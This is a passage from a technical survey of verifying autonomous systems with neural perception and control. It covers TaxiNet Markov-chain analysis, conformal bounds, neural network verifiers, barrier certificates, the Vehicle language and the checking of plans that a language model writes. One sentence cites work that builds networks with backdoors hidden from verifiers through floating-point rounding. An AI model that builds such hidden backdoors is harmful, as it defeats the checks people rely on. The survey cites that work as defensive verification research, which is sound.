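The error rates, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's movement together form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. As before, the aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or exceeds the 35-degree heading limit.

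Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. The published tables imply a 27% chance of a needless right turn, mainly because the network often reports a straight heading as a left one. After this turn the aircraft is right of centre and heading right. The chance of a second right turn, which would exceed the heading limit, is then 3.7%. The chance of exceeding the limit in the first two moves is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps.

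The absolute figures depend heavily on a coarse model in which a single wrong command can shift the aircraft by a whole position band and a whole heading band, so they are more useful for comparing two versions of the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues compared TaxiNet with and without a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. To build the guard, they used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts.

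| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Correct position band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading band | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Correct heading band when heading right | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Exceeding the heading limit within two moves (calculated from the published rates) | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Average accuracy improved by only a few percentage points, but the chance of this early failure fell by more than half. The guard helps most when the aircraft is heading right, where the original network performs worst and a wrong command does the most damage.

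### Allowing for limited data

The rates in a confusion matrix are estimates. For instance, TaxiNet never classified an aircraft at the far left as being right of centre, but only 398 images showed an aircraft there. If these images are independent, the true rate of this error could be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used FACT, a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the probability of failure from the counts behind each rate. It was much slower than using single estimates. Within two hours, FACT could not get beyond a horizon of N = 4, which allows only three moves in their code. Even then, they had to treat every error absent from the data as impossible. This simplification made very little difference in a smaller test that FACT could complete with and without it.

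Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the uncertainty into the model itself. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its perception module detects the obstacle. They build the perception model in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be wrong about any of the bins with a probability of at most α, they allow each of n bins a probability of α/n.
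3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the bin. They estimate these changes by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

Their synthetic test shows why the third step matters. The true detection rate falls from 73% at 25 metres to 50% at 35 metres and 27% at 45 metres. A bin that covers this whole range has an average rate of about 50%. With enough data, the confidence interval shrinks towards 50%, although the true rate at 45 metres is only about half that. Smaller bins reduce this problem, but each contains less data, so the confidence intervals are wider.

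The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability is a range. PRISM calculates the lowest probability of safety that these ranges allow. For a car starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, the resulting range contained the true probability of safety for every bin size tested. Without the widening step, it did so only for very small bins. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures the variation within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this was largely true in their case studies, which also included a real object detector in the CARLA driving simulator, but they have not proved when it holds.

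### Errors that persist from one image to the next

If a car's detector is correct on 99.9% of images and its errors are independent, the chance that it processes 1,000 images in a row without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 20 images a second, 1,000 images last 50 seconds, so the detector would make at least one error on most one-minute drives.

An isolated error may do no harm. In the earlier braking example, the car travels only 1 metre further if it has to wait one more image for a detection. A long run of errors is far more dangerous, but it is very unlikely if errors are independent. The chance that ten particular images in a row are all wrong is then 0.001¹⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰.

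Now suppose the detector is still right on 99.9% of images, but its errors come in runs of 50. About 98% of drives of 1,000 images then contain no error, compared with 37% before. In the other 2%, the detector fails for up to 2.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel 50 metres. Accuracy per image is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell the harmless detector from the dangerous one.

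Real errors tend to come in runs because their causes last. Low sun, a dirty lens or a worn centre line affects many images in succession, and successive images are nearly the same, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. The Markov chain leaves out this dependence and draws each error independently from the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images for each state are independent samples from a distribution that does not change.

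For the two right turns, the tables give the chance of each wrong turn, but not the chance of both on the same trip. If the lighting that causes the second wrong turn always causes the first as well, the chance of both is 3.7% instead of 1%. If the two never share a cause, it could be zero. The tables are compatible with any value from zero to 3.7%, and the range is wider for failures that need more errors in a row.

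The abort rate is even more sensitive to the assumption that images are independent. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so if they are independent, the chance of the ten rejections in a row that trigger an abort is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works well. But if the guard rejects one image, it will probably also reject the next, which the aircraft takes a moment later from almost the same spot. In the extreme case where the guard rejects either all ten or none, the aircraft would abort at nearly 18% of its readings.

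A better remedy than confidence intervals is to add the lasting cause of the errors to the model's state. If the state includes darkness, the model can draw errors typical of the dark at every step. Confidence intervals describe only how well the data determine each error rate, and even perfectly known rates would not show how errors cluster. The intervals also assume independent images, so they are too narrow when the images come from a few continuous recordings.

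### Treating light and dark as separate scenarios

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) adds lighting to the TaxiNet analysis. It splits the images into bright and dark and makes a separate error table for each. TaxiNet identified the correct heading band in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, the network classified the heading as left more often than straight.

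A scenario in their method is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. They summarise each scenario by a matrix A and a vector b. A gives the probability of ending in each safe state from each starting state, and b gives the probability of failing on the way. Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The second part adds the chance of failing in the first scenario to the chance of surviving the first and failing in the second. The interface between scenarios is thus a set of probabilities for where the aircraft is when the light changes. Engineers compute each summary once and can then combine them in any order.

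The following results assume that the aircraft starts in the centre and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Lighting over 40 steps | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the 2023 method, which in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step. Its estimated chance of failure, 30.7%, is ten times the figure for a bright trip and little more than half the figure for a dark one. An operator with only this estimate would have no reason to restrict taxiing to daylight.

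The chance of failure also depends on the aircraft's starting position and heading. On a bright trip that starts in the centre, heading straight, it is 0.9%. The table's 3.0% comes mostly from the remaining 10% of starts, which in the worst case are all at the far right, heading right. The aircraft fails on 22.1% of bright trips that start there.

Often nobody knows in advance how the conditions will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the aircraft's states, together with a limit ε. If φ holds at the start of any scenario, the chance of failing during it must be at most ε, and φ must hold again for the trips that survive. The chance of failing in k scenarios, in whatever order, is then at most

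1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This works like an invariant set, except that the invariant describes probabilities instead of positions. An ε of 1%, which was proved for bright light alone, gives a bound of 9.6% after ten scenarios. Covering any mixture of bright and dark required an ε of 30.6%, and the bound then reaches two thirds after only three scenarios. The rule is sound, but the bound is loose, partly because it has to allow for the worst order of conditions and partly because of the rule itself.

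They also applied the method to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that estimates its position from laser distance measurements. Each bend or straight was a scenario. The worst-case chance of failure was 6.9% for four right-hand bends, 33.8% for four left-hand bends and zero for four straights. The controller can drive any combination of these segments if it receives the true state and starts facing the right way, so perception errors probably explain most of the difference. In the model, the controller always receives the correct segment type.

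Composing summaries saves time on long trips. Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, and longer sequences then added almost no time. A direct calculation with PRISM for 64 bright scenarios took 482 seconds.

Scenarios account only for the lasting causes that engineers have named and collected images for. Watson and colleagues still assume that errors depend only on the current state and the lighting, so their model would treat a run of errors caused by a dirty lens as independent. The lighting in their model also changes abruptly, whereas dusk is gradual. They advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models simplify real systems.

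### Checking the table in a new place

An error table measured at one airport may be wrong at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a check for this. The first two steps, which resemble the method of Cleaveland and colleagues, are to build an interval model from the original data and compute the lowest probability of success the model allows. The third is to collect new data and estimate how likely the new error rates are to fall inside the old intervals.

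Suppose the original data place the rate of "straight" reports in some state between 60% and 75%. In the new environment, the network reports "straight" in 65 of 100 images. Many true rates could have produced this count, including some outside the interval. The researchers first treat all possible rates as equally likely, then update this distribution with the new counts and draw many candidate rates from it. The share of candidates inside the interval is the confidence that the old model still fits. They do this jointly for all possible reports in a state, then take the median over all states.

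They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target despite noise in its estimate of the target's position. The confidence was between 65% and 78% in four unchanged environments, and 0.0000 in ten environments where they shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large, and even the smallest reduced the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model. A deployed system would probably need to detect these smaller shifts.

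For the unchanged environments, which were the best case, the two probabilities combine into the claim that, with 78% confidence, the agent succeeds at least 58% of the time. It actually succeeded in all 1,000 trials. Wider intervals would raise the confidence that the model fits but lower the success rate it guarantees, so the team would need more data to make both figures high.

Taking the median also weakens the check. The researchers chose it because states with few new images would otherwise lower the result. But the median can be high even when almost half the states no longer fit, and those could include the dangerous ones. In TaxiNet, a change that affected only an aircraft at the far right, heading right, would hardly change the median over 15 states. The paper's theorem covers the most cautious version of the method, which uses the worst state instead of the median.

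The second case study used images of a mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. The guaranteed success rate of 99.91% applies to starting points where the car is already close to the top and moving at or near full speed. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is that it scales poorly. Even this problem, which has only two state variables, needed a model with about 23,000 transitions.

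### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a way back from error rates to error bounds. It takes a set of measured errors and returns a bound that a new error will exceed with at most a chosen probability α. Sort N measured errors from smallest to largest. The bound is the error in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 measurements and α = 1%, it is the 990th smallest. The method does not need to know how the errors are distributed, or anything about the network.

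This bound requires the new error and the measured ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities are the same in any order. If so, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and the chance that it ranks above the 990th is at most 1%. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors at successive steps of a drive usually are not, because each one affects the next image through the closed loop.

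Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) describe two ways around this in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. One is to compute a separate bound for each time step across many drives and divide α among the steps. For 100 steps and an overall α of 5%, each step gets 0.05%. The formula then needs at least 1,999 drives to give a bound, and with exactly 1,999 the bound is the largest error recorded at that step. The resulting bounds are usually too loose to be useful.

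The other way is to treat a whole drive as a single sample, measured by its largest error. The steps within a drive can then be strongly dependent on each other. Only the drives have to be exchangeable, which they are if their starting states and conditions all come from the same source. With 99 drives and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest of these largest errors. With probability at least 95%, no error in the next drive exceeds it.

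If errors are large only in some states, a single bound for the whole drive is needlessly loose in the others. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example, or a laser beam may reflect badly at certain angles to a wall. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions, give each its own bound, and use a search algorithm to choose regions that keep the bounds tight. They then compute all the states the vehicle could reach if errors stay within these bounds. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), calls the bounds an "interface" between neural perception and symbolic verification. The bounds are in effect a perception contract that holds with a stated probability over a whole drive.

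The researchers tested the method on the mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensing. In both cases, it produced much smaller sets of reachable states than a leading method that varies the bound by time step.

Even when engineers sample whole drives, the closed loop can break exchangeability in another way. Suppose they measure errors with one controller, compute the bounds, and then change the controller to exploit those bounds. The new controller takes the car to different places, so its drives no longer come from the same distribution as the measured ones. The formal guarantee no longer holds, even though the perception network hasn't changed, and the engineers have to record new drives. In contract terms, perception's assumption now includes the controller.

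The 95% is also an average over all drives. If 5% of the recorded drives took place at night, a valid bound could fail on every night drive and hold on all the others. Engineers can compute separate bounds for day and night, but each needs its own data. The amount of data also limits how strong the claim can be, because the formula gives no bound unless N is at least 1/α − 1. To get an error bound that fails on at most one drive in a million, a team would have to record at least 999,999 drives under the conditions of use.

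## Verifying learned controllers and joining their proofs to the rest

Perception passes the controller a few numbers, such as a gap and a speed. If the controller is also a neural network, engineers can describe the situations it has to handle as ranges of those numbers, without a camera model. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Its designers wrote nine properties for it, including that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers can express this property as a range for each input and a comparison between the outputs.

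### Bounding a network's output

To check such a property, a verifier has to bound the output for every input in a range. Take a network with two ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

The simplest method bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method allows x to have different values in the two terms.

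Splitting on the state of the second unit gives the exact range of y. If x is negative or zero, the unit outputs zero and y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is positive, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The range is therefore 0 to 1. The first unit needs no split because its input is never negative.

Verifiers try to avoid case splits by bounding ReLU with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Suppose y = x + 1 − ReLU(x). The upper line gives y ≥ (x + 1)/2, so y is at least 0. The lower line gives y ≤ x + 1 − αx, which allows values up to 2 when α = 0 but gives the exact maximum of 1 when α = 1.

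The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines both techniques. It adjusts slopes such as α to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem where they are still too loose. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the usual sequence:

1. Search for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a violation.
2. If there is none, compute linear bounds for the whole range of inputs.
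3. If the bounds do not settle the question, split the range and bound each part. Repeat until every part passes, a counterexample appears or the time runs out.

This is called branch and bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The verifier can split the range of an input, as in step 3, or the state of a unit, as in the example.

The computation needed depends on the number of uncertain units, those whose input can be either positive or negative. Twenty uncertain units have up to 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of states, and 50 have up to about 10¹⁵. Verifiers usually need far fewer splits, because loose bounds are good enough wherever the network satisfies the property by a wide margin. Splitting inputs also scales exponentially, since ten pieces per input make 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for five.

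### Following the loop step by step

A bound on the brake command does not show that the car stops in time. One way to show this is to compute reachable sets. The verifier treats the controller and the equations of motion as a single function and computes a set that contains every possible next state from the starting set. It then uses that set as the starting set for the next step. If no set contains a collision, the car is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed.

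The overestimates can accumulate over successive steps. With perfect perception, the lane-keeping car from earlier moves from x to x − 0.5x, which halves its distance from the centre. If a verifier bounds the two terms separately, a range of −1 to 1 metres becomes −1.5 to 1.5 metres after one step. After ten steps, the range extends 58 metres either side of the centre, although the real car is within a millimetre of it. Linear bounds avoid this error because they combine the terms into 0.5x. They do not prevent the error from storing each reachable set as a box, which discards any relation between the variables, such as "the car is slow whenever the gap is short".

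*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools of this kind rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. At 20 steps a second, 300 steps cover 15 seconds, enough for an emergency stop but not for a journey. However, if a later set fits inside the starting set, the same steps repeat and the system is safe for ever.

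### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate proves safety for unlimited time without computing any reachable sets. A barrier function h gives each state a safety margin, and the system should stay where h ≥ 0. For the braking car and a stationary obstacle, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/2a

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate of at most kh, where k is a positive constant. As the margin approaches zero, the permitted rate does too, so h never becomes negative. If the controller brakes at b metres per second squared, the condition works out as

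v(1 − b/a) ≤ kh

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², and k is 1 per second. Its stopping distance is 25 metres, so a gap of 45 metres leaves a margin of 20 metres, and the controller does not have to brake yet. At 35 metres it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 metres it has to brake fully. If a network computes b from d and v, a verifier can check the inequality over a rectangle of gaps and speeds.

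A Lyapunov function V proves stability. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For the lane-keeping car with perfect perception, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Verifiers check these conditions over a box of states, but the system might leave the box. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore restricts the check to states in which V is below some limit. The verifier must show that, from each of these states, V falls and the next state is still inside the box. These states then form an invariant set.

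The tutorial also gives a version for systems with disturbances, which can include perception errors. If perception in the lane example is wrong by e, the next position satisfies |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5|e|. With V = |x|, the condition holds for errors of up to 1 metre, the same limit that the earlier calculation gave for a single error bound across the whole lane. The bound on perception error can therefore be read directly from the controller's proof.

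For complicated systems, nobody knows a suitable formula for the certificate, so researchers train a second network to represent it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a procedure in which the network learns from sampled states, and a solver then uses the full model of the system to check the certificate's conditions for all states. If the solver finds a state that violates them, training continues with that state added to the data. Mistakes in training cannot make the final proof wrong, because the proof depends only on the last check.

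Training can also make this check easier. Because alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds are differentiable, developers can train the networks to improve the bounds as well as the values at sampled states. According to the tutorial, a model trained this way for a simulated quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

### The size of problem that verifiers can handle

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compared linear bounds with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. They used a desktop computer with an older graphics card and six benchmark problems:

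| Units per layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

The first and last networks are the same size, but the last took over a thousand times longer to verify, so the number of units is a poor guide to verification time. The verifier needed the most regions in places where the certificate or its condition was close to zero. The number of state variables also affects the time.

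These certificates prove less than the braking example does. A *control* barrier function shows that every state in the set has some safe command, but not that a particular learned controller will choose it. Engineers need either a separate proof that the controller chooses safe commands or a filter that replaces its unsafe ones.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) relies on a ReLU network being made of linear pieces. The toy network above has two between −1 and 1, one sloping and one level. The program lists all the pieces of a Lyapunov function V and checks each separately. A linear piece has its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. Its slope is constant, so the only nonlinearity left when checking that V falls is in the system's motion.

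In their introductory example, a network with eight units divides the states of a two-variable system into 16 regions. Ten of these regions contain violations, which go back into training. They report that the program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. But they also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method can solve it efficiently in the worst case, which is also true of network verification in general.

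### From scaled inputs to metres and seconds

Developers usually scale a network's inputs before training, so a speed of 15 m/s might enter the network as 0.5. A network verifier works with the scaled numbers, while the proof about the car uses metres and seconds. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap.

Suppose the training code divides speeds by 30, but the engineer who writes the verifier's query divides them by 40. To cover speeds up to 30 m/s, the engineer asks about inputs from 0 to 0.75. For this network, those inputs represent speeds only up to 22.5 m/s. The verifier answers the query correctly, but the car's behaviour at higher speeds remains unproved.

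The standard query language, VNN-LIB, makes such mistakes hard to notice. It has no formally defined meaning, and a requirement that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Discrete inputs cause another problem. If a switch enters the network as 0 or 1, a query usually covers every value in between, so the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which no switch can produce.

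Daggitt and colleagues address this with Vehicle, a specification language. They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of this system, they choose a property ψ of the network and prove two statements:

ψ(N)

for every f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

ψ is the network's contract. A network verifier proves the first statement, and engineers prove the second in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. The second statement doesn't refer to any particular network, so its proof still holds after the network is retrained. Earlier researchers had divided a proof this way but joined the halves by hand.

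Engineers write ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into three forms: a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra). This removes the risk that two people write slightly different versions of ψ.

### A car in a crosswind

The main example is a car that must stay on a straight road in a changing wind. At each step, the wind w changes by at most 1 unit. The car's position p, measured from the middle of the road, becomes p′ = p + v + w′, where v is its sideways velocity and w′ is the new wind. A sensor reads the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network computes a correction N(s′, s) from the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and the software adds this correction to the velocity.

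The contract ψ says that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

|N(s′, s) − (s − 2s′)| < 1.25

The correction s − 2s′ cancels the car's position, its velocity and the present wind. If the readings were exact and the network computed precisely this value, the next position would equal the next change in the wind, so the car would be at most 1 unit from the middle. The sensor errors can add at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's deviation from this value adds less than 1.25, so the car's next position is less than 3 units from the middle. The next reading is therefore between −3.25 and 3.25, and the contract applies again.

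By induction, a car that starts in a safe state stays on a road that extends 3 units to each side for any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in all four provers, and they note that automatic reachability tools could not have proved it. The network verifier proves only one inequality over a square of sensor readings.

### A device that doses antibiotics

The second example involves continuous change. A network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its five inputs are the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age, weight and blood concentration of the drug. That concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

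After each dose, the concentration from that dose rises to a peak and then decays. Daggitt and colleagues assume that the device waits at least until this peak before giving another dose, so the concentration left from earlier doses can only fall. The contract requires the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to be within the limit. Induction over the doses then shows that the total concentration always stays within the limit.

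The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses derivatives to locate the peak. Marabou cannot handle the exponentials in the formula, so the specification replaces them with upper and lower approximations, which are proved valid in Rocq. The Rocq proof covers any patient whose absorption and elimination rates are positive and unequal. But Marabou checks the network for only one set of values at a time, so a patient with other values needs another run.

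Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. It is still a demonstration that uses a network trained on simulated data and a model that treats the body as a single volume of blood. The contract also rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy it.

### Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

The theorem prover accepts ψ(N) as an axiom, or in Isabelle/HOL as an explicit assumption, based on Marabou's result, and does not check the network itself. The proof therefore depends on Marabou and on Vehicle's translation as well as on the prover. The code that connects Vehicle to training and verification tools is about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. Errors in the training part do not make the proof unsound, since Marabou checks the finished network, but an error in the queries could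 lead the prover to accept ψ(N) when it is false.

The Agda and Rocq versions also store a fingerprint of the network file and check that the file has not changed since verification. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions do not yet do this, so somebody could retrain the network and keep using the old proof.

A bug in the verifier is most dangerous when the verifier reports success. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it is much harder to confirm that none exists. Marabou can write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two such checkers. One is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. The other runs in Imandra and uses exact arithmetic, but is slower. In their 2025 comparison, alpha-beta-CROWN did not produce such proofs. Daggitt and colleagues expect to connect proof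 checking to Vehicle in future.

Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the program in the vehicle. Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the computer cannot store the intermediate sum exactly, while subtracting first gives 1. The order of operations can vary with the processor and the software library. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not record it.

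Cordeiro and colleagues cite two studies that exploited the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard found floating-point inputs that violate properties a verifier had proved for real numbers. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect unless it accounts for rounding. Ordinary rounding errors in a small controller are probably far smaller than the margins in these examples, but somebody could design a network to amplify them.

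Networks that use only integers avoid the problem with the order of operations, but they need different verification methods. Verifying the actual code would be the most direct solution, but neural network code is often too large and complex for current software verifiers. Engineers can also leave a margin in the contract. In the crosswind example, they could prove that the network deviates by less than 1.2 instead of 1.25. The car would then stay on the road as long as the installed program's output is within 0.05 of the value in the proof. Engineers would have to establish that limit for the car's processor and software library.

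## Planners, language models and the interface to control

Even a fully verified controller will drive a robot into a wall if the planner gives it a path that leads there. The planner usually works with a simplified model in which the robot follows commands exactly, so the contract between planner and controller has to account for the difference between this model and the real robot.

### What a planner and a controller owe each other

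The planner guarantees that the controller can follow its paths. For a wheeled robot, this means limits on speed, on how sharply a path bends, and on how far each new target is from the last. The controller assumes that paths stay within these limits and guarantees a maximum tracking error, the farthest the robot may stray from the path. If a path includes a right-angled turn at full speed, the tracking guarantee no longer applies.

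Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide has to pass through a 1.5-metre gap. Its tracking error is at most 0.3 metres, and perception may misplace the gap by up to 0.2 metres. If the planner aims for the middle, the robot has (1.5 − 0.6)/2 = 0.45 metres to spare on each side. In the worst case the two errors add up to 0.5 metres, and the robot hits the edge. A sound planner must therefore reject any gap narrower than 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 metres.

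The robot would usually get through. If the two errors were independent and equally likely to take any value within their bounds, they would total more than 0.45 metres only about 1% of the time. Engineers call a method conservative if it rejects safe behaviour because it cannot rule out an accident. About 99% of the refusals here would be unnecessary, but a robot that went through such gaps 1,000 times a day would hit an edge about ten times a day.

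A more detailed contract can let the planner accept some gaps it would otherwise reject. If the controller guarantees a tracking error of at most 0.15 metres at low speed, the robot needs only 0.35 metres of clearance on each side, and the planner can accept the gap with a speed limit. Engineers should also check that they have not counted an error twice. A tracking error measured with external cameras already includes the robot's error in estimating its own position, and the 0.2 metres may include that error too.

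If the obstacle moves, the margin also has to cover the age of the data. The warehouse robot that Damera and colleagues studied must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker, with a perception error of up to 0.30 metres and data up to 0.4 seconds old. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and the worker walks towards it at 1 metre per second, they come 0.6 metres closer in 0.4 seconds. The controller then has to keep a reported distance of at least 1.3 metres to be sure of an actual clearance of 0.40 metres.

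### Safety in the lower layer, progress in the upper

A planner may update its target only a few times a second, while the machine moves continuously. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract framework for such layered systems. It treats safety separately from liveness, the requirement that something good, such as reaching a goal, eventually happens.

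The lower layer is responsible for safety alone. It has to keep the system inside an invariant set whatever the planner commands. Progress needs both layers. The planner's simplified model shows that its plan converges to the goal, and this carries over to the real system, to within a tolerance, if three conditions hold:

- **Downward:** successive targets differ by no more than the controller assumes.
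- **Upward:** by the next planning step, the controller is close enough to its target to keep the planner's prediction error within an agreed bound.
- **Timing:** the planner waits at least as long between updates as the controller needs to settle.

The planner and the controller rely on each other, but the planner computes each target from the latest measurement alone. The proof can therefore proceed one step at a time, like the earlier induction for circular contracts.

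To enforce safety, the framework places a reference governor between the two layers. The controller follows an intermediate target v, which moves towards the planner's target at a speed that depends on the margin

Γ(v) − V(e)

V(e) measures how far the system is from the target v, and Γ(v) is the largest value of V at which the system is certain to stay within every limit. When the margin between V(e) and Γ(v) reaches zero, v stops moving until the controller has brought the system closer to it. In a corridor, v would stop moving towards a wall while the robot was still swinging widely around v.

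Many designs instead use a filter that changes the controller's commands when they become dangerous. Takayama and colleagues object that such a filter also changes how the controller tracks its target, so the planner can no longer rely on the stated tracking error. The governor changes only the target, so the controller's proof still holds.

The case study is a simulated energy store with a battery and a supercapacitor on a 400-volt bus. The supercapacitor absorbs fast disturbances, while the battery moves towards a target charge. Every 0.5 seconds, the planner updates its plan for the next 10 seconds. The voltage has to stay between 380 and 420 volts. In the simulation it stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 volts, and the battery reached its target in about 3.8 seconds.

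The proof gives a conservative settling time of 0.43 seconds, but the simulated system settled in about 0.23. The proved time limits updates to 2.3 a second, whereas the observed time would allow more than four. The researchers could not use the observed time, because one run does not show that the system always settles that quickly. To get the proved time below 0.5 seconds, they had made the control loop four times faster, which required a supercapacitor whose current can change faster.

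Prediction errors also add up over the planning horizon, so the planner needs wider margins for later steps. It predicts the battery's charge to within about 0.06 ampere-seconds per step, which requires a margin of 1.2 ampere-seconds by the end of the horizon. For the supercapacitor, the error is about 1.75 ampere-seconds per step. The planner therefore treats the supercapacitor's charge limits as soft, which means it is designed to stay within them but is not guaranteed to.

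The simulation was a mild test because the voltage started only 0.3 volts off target and the controller was given the main load and its rate of change in advance. Safety does not depend on the planner, except for the battery, whose controller follows the planner's command for battery current directly, without the governor. Only the planner's own constraints keep that current within its limits, so a faulty planner could cause it to exceed them.

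### Checking a language model's plan

The planner in the energy store is an optimisation program. For robots that take instructions in ordinary language, developers increasingly use a language model as the planner, and its plans may include steps that are impossible or forbidden. A program can check such a plan before the robot moves if the plan consists of symbols with defined meanings.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that are both generally capable and verifiable, uses the example instruction "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick up the book, the robot must be near it with an empty gripper, and the book must be on the table. Afterwards, the robot is holding the book, and the book is no longer on the table. A checker starts from the current state, applies the actions in order, and rejects the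 plan at the first action whose preconditions do not hold. If the language model omits the step that moves the robot to the table, the plan fails at "pick up".

Temporal logic adds rules about the whole course of the task, such as avoiding a region until the robot reaches its goal. The checker converts the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks which parts of the task are done, and runs the plan through it. Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a plan satisfies or violates a rule, a quantity called robustness. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes this measure. For the spare room in the 1.5-metre gap, robustness is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 metres, so the planner has to gain 0.05 metres of room.

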